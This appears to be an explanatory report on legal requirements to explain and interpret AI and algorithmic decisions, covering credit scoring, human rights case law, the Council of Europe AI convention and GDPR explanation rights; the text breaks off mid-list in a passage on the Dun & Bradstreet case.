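# Explainability and interpretability requirements for AI in human rights law and legal accountability

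## What is the difference between explaining an output and interpreting a model?

Explainability and interpretability requirements oblige the makers or users of an AI system to give an account of it. Some rules require an account of a particular result, others require an account of how the system works, and a fair number are unclear about which they require. They matter most where a result affects someone's rights, as when a bank rejects a loan application based on a computed score or a court reads a risk score before sentencing. Some of these rules come from human rights law and data protection law, and others from newer statutes, above all the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Computer scientists study the same problem as explainable AI, and they use most of the same terms as lawyers but often mean different things by them.

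If a bank refuses a woman a loan after a computer scores her application, she might ask why the bank refused her. She might also ask how the system scores people in general, for instance whether it marks down everyone who has recently moved. Or she might ask what happens inside the model as it turns her data into a score.

An *explanation* of an output is an account of why a system gave a particular result for a particular person or case. An *interpretation* of a model is an account of how the model computes its results, drawn from its rules, weights or internal activity. An applicant's question about how the system treats people in general can fall under either heading, because someone could answer it by examining the model itself or by observing its results for many applicants.

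A bank could answer all of these questions truthfully without telling the applicant whether the refusal was right. For that, she needs *reasons* in the legal sense, the grounds in fact and law that make a decision acceptable. If a model marks down applicants from one district, each refusal has a causal explanation, but there may be no lawful ground for any of them.

### What there is to read in a model

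A trained model, in its simplest form, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. The inputs are facts about the applicant, such as income, debts and late payments. The formula multiplies each input by a number, its *weight*, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a fixed starting value. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit the records of which past borrowers repaid and which did not. The bank then sets a threshold and refuses applicants who score below it. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses a closely related formula called logistic regression. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company gave interpretability as a reason for this choice.

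The German credit agency SCHUFA has gone further and turned its new score into a points table. The score is the sum of the points earned on twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. According to PwC Legal, the previous version used about 250 data points. A person with no payment disruptions on record gets 264 points for that criterion, while someone who has just settled one gets 100, which later rises to 135. The expatriate guide Expatica reports that having no current instalment loan is worth up to 61 points.

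Suppose the refused applicant has 640 points, has just settled an old unpaid bill, and faces a bank that refuses everyone under 700. Her record earned 100 of those points. A clean record would have earned 264, bringing her total to 804, so the unpaid bill caused the refusal. Waiting will raise the 100 to 135, but if nothing else changes, her total of 675 will still be too low. She can work this out by hand because the table is both the model and the explanation.

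A large neural network also consists of weights and sums. But it computes many different weighted sums of the inputs, applies a simple nonlinear rule to each result (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and repeats the process on the new values several times. The nonlinear rule prevents the network from being reduced to a points table. Suppose one unit of the network computes years at the current address minus recent credit enquiries, with negative results set to zero. For someone with five years and two enquiries, the unit yields 3, and a sixth year would raise it to 4. For someone with two years and five enquiries, it yields 0, and a third year would leave it at 0. The effect of another year at the same address depends on the number of enquiries, so no fixed number of points can represent it.

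That is one unit with two inputs, but the networks that Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) describe in *Get Your Act Together* have many millions of learned values, and large language models have far more. Later units take in the outputs of earlier ones, so most of them don't correspond to anything a loan officer has a word for. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the parts of a network and what they compute, but nobody can do this just by looking at the weights.

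Linear models, decision trees and rule lists, which the literature usually lists as *inherently interpretable*, fit that label only when the particular model is small enough for a person to follow from input to output. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A table with twelve rows passes, but one with ten thousand rows fails even though the formula is of the same kind. A compact neural network might therefore be easier to follow than a sprawling decision tree. Weights can also mislead. In one of Lipton's examples, the association between vaccination and flu risk comes out positive or negative depending on whether the model has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

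### Explaining without reading

People routinely explain outputs without examining the process that produced them. A loan officer who rejects an applicant can usually give a reason, and Lipton observes that such explanations may be useful even though the brain behind them is a *black box*, a system whose workings nobody can follow.

A second procedure produces a *post-hoc explanation* after the model has given its output, often by feeding the model altered inputs and recording how the output changes. Feature attribution methods, the best known of which are SHAP and LIME, use such results to estimate how much each input contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision.

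Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, drew a further distinction that is still in use. A *local* account covers a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application in their example. A *global* account covers general patterns, which someone looking for bias would want. Local accounts are easier to produce. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, give the usual argument: the boundary between accepted and refused applicants may have any shape across the whole population, but it is probably simple close to one applicant, much as a short stretch of a circle looks straight. The approximation holds only near that applicant, so "Your debts counted most" may be true for her but not for someone else.

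An explanation may also be false for the person it concerns. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that includes only inputs that influenced the output, leaves out only inputs that did not, and covers the whole of the model's rationale. If the model discriminates, an explanation is faithful when it correctly shows this.

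One common measure treats the explanation as a small stand-in model and counts how often it predicts the same output as the original. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues score perfect agreement as one and hold that post-hoc explanations always score lower because they only approximate the model. Courts should be careful with this score, because a stand-in that agrees with the model on 95 of 100 applicants may disagree with it on the applicant in the case. Two models can also agree on every output but use different factors to reach them. If postcode and income are closely linked in a town, a stand-in that uses postcodes could reproduce decisions the real model based on income. If an applicant suspects discrimination by district, their case depends on which of the two the real model used.

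### Causes and grounds

Neither explaining an output nor interpreting a model provides the legal reasons for a decision, even when the account is perfectly faithful to the model. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call explanations descriptive and justifications normative. An explanation connects the data with the decision, while a justification assesses the decision against a rule outside the system.

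SCHUFA's table shows how much explaining an output can differ from interpreting a model. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations, collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. Time at the current address affects the score, and a consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A 22-year-old in Saxony objected that the score treats short histories as a risk when they are simply a result of being young. Another complainant reported more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds, no debts, and a score of 695.

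The consumer in Hesse already had an explanation. He or she knew that the flat counted and wanted to know what justified counting it. An answer would have to show that people who have recently moved default more often, and that a lender may fairly hold this against someone who has not defaulted. A points table shows neither of these things. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such complaints are, but one case is enough to show that a person can have an explanation and still lack a justification.

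### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

The applicant may be unable to find out how the system works for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes opacity that comes from deliberate secrecy by companies or states, from technical illiteracy, and from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it operates.

Publishing the source code is a popular demand, but it addresses only secrecy. An applicant who cannot read code is no better off for having it. She could hire an expert, which would be enough for an ordinary program or a model the size of SCHUFA's. But the expert could not explain a large neural network's decision from its code either. That code is fairly short and sets out the order of the multiplications and the training procedure, which reveal little about any one refusal. The weights make this model refuse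 her where another would accept her. If the bank publishes those as well, the secrecy is gone, but the expert still has several million numbers to interpret.

SCHUFA worked on all of these at once. It disclosed the points, cut the number of criteria, and built an online tool that it says lets people calculate their score without statistical expertise. But some of the people in vzbv's report could not tell which factors had lowered their rating, and some who asked got only general information. This may be partly because they were comparing the new score with their old one, and a table for the new score cannot explain why it is lower than the old one.

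### The words themselves

Researchers have not agreed on how to define explainability and interpretability. *GFGE* (2026) finds three positions in the literature: that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, that it must be explainable before anyone can interpret it, and that the two words are synonyms. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants thought the words were interchangeable, while 10 of the 15 tied interpretability to a model's inner workings. Doshi-Velez and Kim merge the two terms by calling a system interpretable if it can be explained to people or presented in terms they understand. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish them with the example of a simple linear formula, which is interpretable even though showing its weights to a layperson explains nothing.

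Official texts also use the terms inconsistently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, nearly reverses the technical usage. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in context. NIST is now revising the framework. The EU's AI Act mixes the terms within one statute. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* is headed "Transparency" and requires that deployers, the bodies that use a high-risk system, be able to "interpret a system's output". *Recital 72* in the preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, instead aims for deployers to understand how the system works.

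Gyevnar and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the word *transparency*. Computer scientists usually use it to mean a property of the algorithm, while lawyers use it to mean a property of the whole arrangement of system, users, owners and public. Lawyers also value transparency as a means to other ends, such as assigning blame when an output is wrong. A chart of model weights may therefore not give a lawyer the transparency they asked for.

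From here on, this report refers to *explanations* of outputs and *interpretations* of models, whichever term a source uses. A global explanation is therefore an account of many outputs taken together. *Reasons* has its legal meaning.

### Who is asking

Whether an account is adequate depends on who asks for it. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it, with a data scientist who has to debug the same model. An answer that satisfies one is nearly useless to the other. Judges and regulators have different needs again. The right-hand column below lists what would serve each of these people, though current methods may not be able to deliver it.

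| Who asks | What they need to know | Which account could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person (the person about whom someone makes the decision) | Why she got this result, whether the data were correct, what would change it | A local explanation, plus reasons if she means to contest the decision |
| Judge | Whether the decision was lawful, and whether the account in evidence matches what the system did | Reasons, with a local explanation whose faithfulness someone has tested |
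| Regulator | How the system treats groups of people over many cases | A global explanation, and an interpretation where the model is simple enough |
| Developer | Why the model makes errors and which part to repair | An interpretation of the model, with local explanations of single failures |

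## Why have human rights law and courts asked governments to explain algorithmic decisions?

Courts have based demands for explanation on older rights that people can hardly use without knowing why an authority decided against them. The main human rights treaties do not mention algorithms and contain no general right to an explanation. Most of the older rights appear in both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 United Nations treaty, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

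| Right | ICCPR | European Convention | EU Charter | Why it depends on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective remedy | Article 2(3) | Article 13 | Article 47 | A person has to point to an error before a court can correct it |
| Fair trial, including equality of arms | Article 14 | Article 6 | Article 47 | Nobody can answer evidence that only the other side understands |
| Non-discrimination | Articles 2(1) and 26 | Article 14 and Protocol 12 | Article 21 | Whether unequal treatment is lawful often depends on the ground for it |
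| Privacy | Article 17 | Article 8 | Articles 7 and 8 | A court cannot weigh an intrusion without knowing what the authority does with the data |
| Good administration | – | – | Article 41 | The right itself includes a duty to give reasons |

*Equality of arms* means each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against its opponent. Only Article 41 of the Charter explicitly mentions reasons, and it applies to the EU's own institutions, though national authorities usually owe a similar duty under domestic law. For the other rights, judges had to infer that reasons were necessary, and they did so long before any authority used machine learning.

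In 1987 the EU's Court of Justice heard the case of Georges Heylens, a Belgian football trainer working in Lille. The French sports ministry had refused to recognise his diploma, citing a committee's adverse opinion that gave no reasons. The court held that the ministry had to tell Heylens its reasons, so that he could decide with full knowledge of the facts whether it was worth going to court.

In another case, a Greek military court convicted an air force officer named Hadjianastassiou of disclosing military secrets. He had five days to appeal on points of law, but he received the full text of the judgment only weeks later. He had to file before then and gave only general grounds, so the next court dismissed his appeal as too vague. The European Court of Human Rights found in 1992 that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because a defendant can make use of an appeal only if the court states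 the reasons for its decision clearly enough.

### From a missing reason to a lost case

Software can put many people in the officer's position at once. Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and a program called BOSCO checks who qualifies. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, describes a woman who applied under the income test. As a pensioner and widow, she qualified even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO turned her down.

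If she receives only the result, she has to guess the reason for it. The ministry may hold the wrong data about her, the program may apply the wrong rule, or the law may really exclude her. If the data are wrong, she needs an income certificate. If the program ignores the rule on widows, she needs to cite that rule, because the certificate would only confirm that she earns too much. If the law excludes her, a complaint isn't worth making. A lawyer who doesn't know the reason can't tell her which of these applies, so she has to weigh the cost of a complaint against an unknown chance of winning. Many people would sensibly give up, and no court would review their cases.

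If she carries on, the ministry can find out what its program did, but she can't. A judge could still compare her papers with the statute and might well correct the decision in her case. But the judge would have no reason, from the file, to suspect that the program treats other widows the same way, and the next widow would have to start from the beginning.

### Scores and rules that outsiders could not check

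The best-known early case rests on the United States Constitution rather than a human rights treaty, but the reasoning is much the same. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program that estimates how much a teacher's pupils gained on standardised tests compared with pupils across the state. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. The software company SAS kept the equations and code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores itself.

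In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered whether this denied the teachers due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a continuing contract. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. Their expert could not either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Each score depended on everyone else's, and the district had told teachers it would not correct an individual faulty score because that would require rerunning the analysis for everyone.

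Judge Stephen Smith called the scores a "mysterious 'black box'" and let the due process claim go ahead. He reasoned that if a policy of relying on secret algorithms is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to drop the policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The teachers already knew that their pupils had gained less than the program predicted, so an explanation of the output would not have helped them much. They wanted to recalculate their scores, which required the equations and the data, and therefore an interpretation of the model.

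In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled for teachers who had challenged an algorithm's decisions. The education ministry had used the algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts after a school reform. The program sent some to distant provinces or to a type of school they had not chosen, and nobody could tell them how it had distributed the places. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form, which the public must be able to know and a judge must be able to review in full. That includes who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it applies.

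The Italian judges also found that publishing a formula would not be enough, and required the authority to add explanations that translate it into the legal rule behind it. In a further judgment that December, the court rejected commercial secrecy as an objection, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The Italian approach therefore puts some of the burden on the supplier, whereas the Texas judge had let SAS keep its secrets and put the burden on the school district.

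BOSCO led to a dispute over the program's code. An electricity supplier enters an applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag without giving reasons. The supplier has to follow the result. The government had tightened the rules after a court ruling in 2016 and made existing recipients register again by the end of 2018. FSFE puts the number approved at close to 1.5 million, against 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Together with the individual complaints, these figures were a good reason to examine the program, but they don't prove it was faulty, since stricter rules and people failing to apply would also reduce the number approved.

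Civio (2025), the Madrid non-profit that received the complaints, first asked for the code in 2018. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and the test results, but not the source code. A specification describes what a program should do, so it cannot reveal mistakes in the code. Two courts upheld the refusal on grounds of intellectual property and security, citing a ministry official's warning that attackers might read applicants' personal data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

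The Spanish Supreme Court reversed this in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (11 September 2025) and ordered access to the code. It accepted that the code is protected by copyright and that disclosing it carries some risk. But the government's experts had described a risk common to all software, which would justify keeping the code of every public program secret. The copyright argument was also weak, because the state had written BOSCO for a public purpose and does not sell it. Civio reports that the judges counted in favour of disclosure that BOSCO decides automatically, gives no reasons, and would repeat any error across thousands of people. They also noted that no independent authority supervises such programs. If the state fears misuse, it can ask the recipient to sign a confidentiality undertaking.

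Civio won as a watchdog exercising a right of access to public information, and the European Court of Human Rights' case law on such organisations supported its claim. It did not have to be an applicant whom BOSCO had refused. This is sensible, since Civio has much more use for several thousand lines of code than the widow does.

Civio obtained an interpretation of BOSCO that is useful, unlike the code of a neural network, because people wrote BOSCO's rules by hand. The precedent applies only in Spain, as FSFE points out, and a ruling on a Dutch app that shows parliamentary debates went against disclosing its code. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) proposes holding public algorithms to the same transparency standards as regulations, because the algorithms settle decisions in advance. The Spanish court had not gone that far. Unlike the Italian judges, it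 held that the program was a tool rather than a regulation or an administrative act.

### Systems that change their own rules

Somebody could in principle have disclosed the rules applied to the teachers in Houston and Italy and the applicants in Spain. But if a system keeps learning while an authority uses it, its rules may change before anyone reads them.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection bill that allowed authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council upheld the provision but required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to the affected person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the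 authority's control and approval. An authority also may not decide by algorithm alone if secrecy laws prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

The French decision connects the two kinds of account, because the authority can promise the person an explanation only if it understands the model well enough itself. The decision bans only algorithms that revise their own rules in use, so it does not rule out a neural network that engineers train once and then freeze. The authority would still have to explain what such a network did, and for a large network that may be just as hard as explaining an algorithm that revises its own rules.

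The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*. Under an EU directive, airlines pass booking data to national authorities, which compare them with police databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. Manual review in 2018 and 2019 showed that, even without machine learning, at least five out of six people picked out by the automated comparison were false matches.

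The court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human review. An official has to check each match individually, which is hard to do if nobody can tell why the program produced it. This opacity might also deprive the passenger of the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees. The court wanted each match to be explainable, and it excluded these systems because they might not make that possible.

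The ruling left some room for secrecy. Authorities need not show passengers the criteria during the administrative stage. But a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide with full knowledge whether to go to court. The judges had written something similar about the football trainer 35 years earlier. If she does go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must she unless state security prevents it.

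### Screening whole populations

When an authority scans thousands of people to find a few, most of them never receive a decision they could appeal. Courts could still review the scanning under privacy law, because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal basis and adequate safeguards for the intrusion itself.

The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits and housing, and flagged people for possible fraud investigations. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. It did not tell people when SyRI flagged them. The claimants suspected that SyRI was a self-learning system. The state denied this but gave the District Court of The Hague too little information to check.

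In February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. Authorities had used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk that the model would link fraud with low income or a migrant background. The judges found that nobody could check whether this had happened, and they declared the legislation without binding effect. To check, they would have needed a global explanation, and probably some view of the model as well.

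In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, decided in August 2020, the English Court of Appeal required more work from the police using the model than insight into the model itself. The police had used live facial recognition in public places to compare passing faces with a watchlist, and may have scanned about 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, argued among other things that the software might make more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not release details of the training data, which it considered commercially confidential.

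A police witness had looked at the alerts and seen no sign of bias. But the police had deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so they could not compare the share of women among false alerts with the share among everyone scanned. If 30 of 100 false alerts concerned women, for example, that would suggest bias against women if they were a tenth of the people scanned, but not if they were half. The court held that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality because it never took reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The court found the manufacturer's secrecy understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. It also found a breach of Article 8 because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

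The equality duty required evidence about error rates. The police could have met it with a properly designed test, without explaining any single match or interpreting the network's internal workings. This makes *Bridges* the easiest of these rulings to apply to modern AI, but also the least useful to someone who wants to know why the system flagged her.

### What the new AI treaty and UN bodies ask for

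The Council of Europe has since written some of this into a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Article 8 requires "adequate" transparency and oversight, adapted to the context and the risk. Article 14, on remedies, applies to systems that can significantly affect human rights. States must ensure that relevant information about these systems is documented and given to the competent bodies and, where appropriate, to the affected person. The information must be sufficient for that person to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards and, where the context calls for it, that people be told they are dealing with a machine.

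Whether information is sufficient under Article 14 thus depends on what the person needs to do with it. A points table would be enough for one applicant and a test report for another, but a bare list of inputs would often be insufficient for both. The treaty's explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) describes as an aid to understanding rather than an authoritative interpretation, distinguishes explainability (why a system produced an output) from interpretability (how the system arrives at its outputs). But the report makes explainability subject to technical feasibility, and a government with an opaque system would surely rely on that. The better reading is that the standard in Article 14 stays the same even when an explanation is infeasible, because the person still has to be able to contest the decision.

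Nobody can enforce the treaty yet because it is not in force. It had 21 signatures by September 2026, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even then, the full obligations will cover only public authorities and companies acting for them, and each state may choose how to address the risks from other private companies.

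United Nations bodies have mostly issued recommendations. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, wrote in 2007 that a convicted person needs a duly reasoned written judgment to use the right to a review. In 2020 the UN committee on racial discrimination recommended that states disclose their use of algorithmic profiling in policing and explain how the systems work, what data they use and how the authorities prevent harm. The UN human rights office went further in 2021 and called for a moratorium on AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had earlier intervened in the SyRI case and warned the Dutch court about the effect of such systems on the poor.

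UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) highlights two of its paragraphs. Paragraph 37 links transparency with the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, because people can hardly challenge an outcome they do not understand. Paragraph 38 provides that people should have access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights.

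Some campaigners want more than any of these bodies or courts has required. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a position page by an American digital rights group, would require systems behind consequential government decisions to be interpretable, explainable and auditable. EFF accepts that many of the most popular AI architectures do not meet this requirement, so the policy would exclude them from such decisions.

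### Is a causal account a legal reason at all?

All this assumes that knowing how a system reached its result helps a person contest it. The Spanish government's lawyers disputed that in the BOSCO case. They argued that the statute, not the program, sets the conditions for the discount, and that a consumer who disagrees with a refusal has to show that she meets those conditions, whether or not the software malfunctioned.

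*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) develops a general version of this thought, but for the opposite purpose, because Górski wants consumers to get more than they do now. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how somebody actually arrived at a result, and the *context of justification*, which is how they defend it to others. Judges have always had to provide the second. Nobody expects a judgment to report the judge's mood or which neurons fired, yet technical explanations of AI often offer something of that sort.

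Górski's main example is credit scoring. An applicant might learn that her age, 55, contributed 40% to her rejection, but not whether a lender is allowed to count age against her or what she could do about it. Figures for the model as a whole can also mislead her, since income may carry half the weight in general while her refusal depended on her credit history. Górski also cites experiments in which lawyers read texts with highlighting on the passages that had most influenced an AI classification. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and did not know how to interpret the highlighting.

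Górski instead asks for a statement of the facts, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them. He compares a bank that buys a credit score with a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a judge may not simply write that the expert has decided the matter. Similarly, the bank shouldn't be able to justify its decision by citing the score alone. On this view, the model can largely remain a black box, so long as the bank explains the role of the score in its decision and defends the outcome.

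*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether machine learning can provide legal explanations. It argues that such explanations presuppose both that someone can understand what caused a decision and that the decision has a normative justification, and that most modern systems cannot meaningfully provide either. Counterfactuals do not solve this problem, because they describe a statistical inference, while the legal question is whether the result is legitimate. Drawing on *Dun & Bradstreet*, the EU court's 2025 ruling on explanation rights in data protection law, the paper concludes that these rights are reassuring but misleading. It proposes a four-part test that ties transparency to justification.

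Both works are right on the central point that an authority has not given reasons if it only sends out a chart of feature weights, even if the chart accurately reflects the model. The complaints about SCHUFA's points table showed this.

The causes of an algorithmic decision still need to be open to scrutiny, because how a decision was reached matters legally for human judges too. A flawless written judgment will not save a verdict if the judge took a bribe, had a stake in the outcome, or relied on evidence that one side never saw. Courts don't ask for a record of the judge's brain activity because they have other ways to check how judges reach decisions, such as rules on disclosure and recusal. An authority that replaces an official with a model loses most of those safeguards and needs something in their place.

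The need for explanation is clearest in discrimination law, where the central question is often what caused a decision. If a lender rejects a woman with heavy debts but would have accepted a man with the same debts, she has suffered discrimination, even though her debts are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. A justification based on her file could not reveal this. Someone has to find out whether her sex, or a proxy for it, changed the result.

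In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to look for fraud. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that the model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Officials then demanded that families repay their benefits. An official could perhaps have justified a demand by pointing to a missing document or an unpaid contribution, which the family could have checked. But the family still would not have learned why the official had examined their file and not their neighbour's.

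Górski's proposals increase the danger. He suggests that large language models might write the justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, supported by a layer of logical rules. He concedes that such texts may be only "seemingly convincing" and sometimes contain invented facts. Even with correct facts, a capable writer can find a presentable ground for almost any refusal, so a system built to produce such grounds will produce one when the real cause was unlawful. The applicant would then be worse off than with no letter, because she would stop looking for the real cause.

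Neither work rules out a use for causal facts. Górski lists contestability among the benefits of technical explanations and gives the example of an applicant who learns that a model discriminates by age and uses this in court. *An Uninterpretable Right* accepts that explanations may help in auditing a system. This concession matters because an audit that finds an unlawful factor is a step towards holding somebody responsible.

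The Spanish Supreme Court replied to the government's lawyers that Spanish law requires authorities to give reasons for automated decisions too, and that BOSCO gave none. It found that the actual reasons for each refusal lay in the parameters written into the code. Civio wanted to compare these with the reasons that should apply under the statute. When a program is made of rules, interpreting it therefore comes very close to stating the authority's working reasons, and there is little difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. The difference remains large for a trained network, because its weights record correlations in past data that no official ever adopted as grounds for a decision.

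Legal reasoning has a place for causal facts. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe it as argument that remains open to defeat, in which one rule favours the claimant, another favours the defendant, and a third settles which prevails. The other side can dispute both the rules and the facts they apply to. If a bank writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, it has made a claim about what its model did, and she is entitled to ask whether the model would have accepted her with the same debts and a different postcode.

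## What must be explained under European data protection law?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a loan applicant in the EU can put such questions to the company that scored her. The regulation binds the *controller*, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Four articles and one recital (a numbered paragraph of the preamble) deal with automated decisions.

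| Provision | When it matters | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When the controller obtains the data, from the person or from someone else | The controller must disclose that it makes automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Whenever the person asks | The same information, in the same words |
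| Article 22 | When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | The decision is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she may ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | When a court interprets Article 22 | The same safeguards, plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" |

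In the GDPR, only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of an automated decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights themselves, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether an applicant refused by an automated system could demand an explanation.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate with a 2016 paper arguing that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. They relied largely on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and expected the regulation to cause difficulties for companies that used machine learning.

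In a 2017 reply, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR guarantees only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of individual decisions. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording and presumably means the same. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had also ruled in 2014, under the older law, that SCHUFA could keep its formula and weights secret.

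Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that Articles 13 to 15 do contain a right to explanation, whether or not it is called that. In their view, information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining how a system works in general can be so easily separated from explaining an individual decision. A model normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands the model and has the applicant's data can explain her result. This is plainly true of a points table, but only true in principle of a large neural network.

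Wachter and colleagues' argument about timing is sound for Articles 13 and 14 but weaker for Article 15, because a person can make an Article 15 request after the refusal, when there is a decision to explain. The EU's Court of Justice also took this view in February 2025, after settling who owes the explanation.

### When a score is already a decision

A customer refused by a bank may find that nobody admits to having made the decision. The bank refers her to the credit agency, which replies that it only supplied a probability and that the bank decided. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a lawyer's guest comment on the German site netzpolitik.org, calls this organised irresponsibility.

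The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding*, case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind the credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision, given that the lender made the final decision on the loan.

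The court held that producing the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency would owe no explanation if it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one without knowing how the agency had computed the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

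This makes the agency's duty depend on how lenders use its score. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below a threshold. At the second, a loan officer reads the applicant's payslips and gives the score little weight. SCHUFA has made an automated decision only in the first case, although it calculated the score in the same way for both. The applicant usually cannot tell which kind of bank she is dealing with, and this later became the main issue in the German courts.

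### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what the explanation must contain, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a mobile phone contract in Austria for 10 euros a month. The operator refused a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

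CK still did not get an explanation. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. That contradicted the refusal. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city replied that the agency had already done enough, though it had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

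- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

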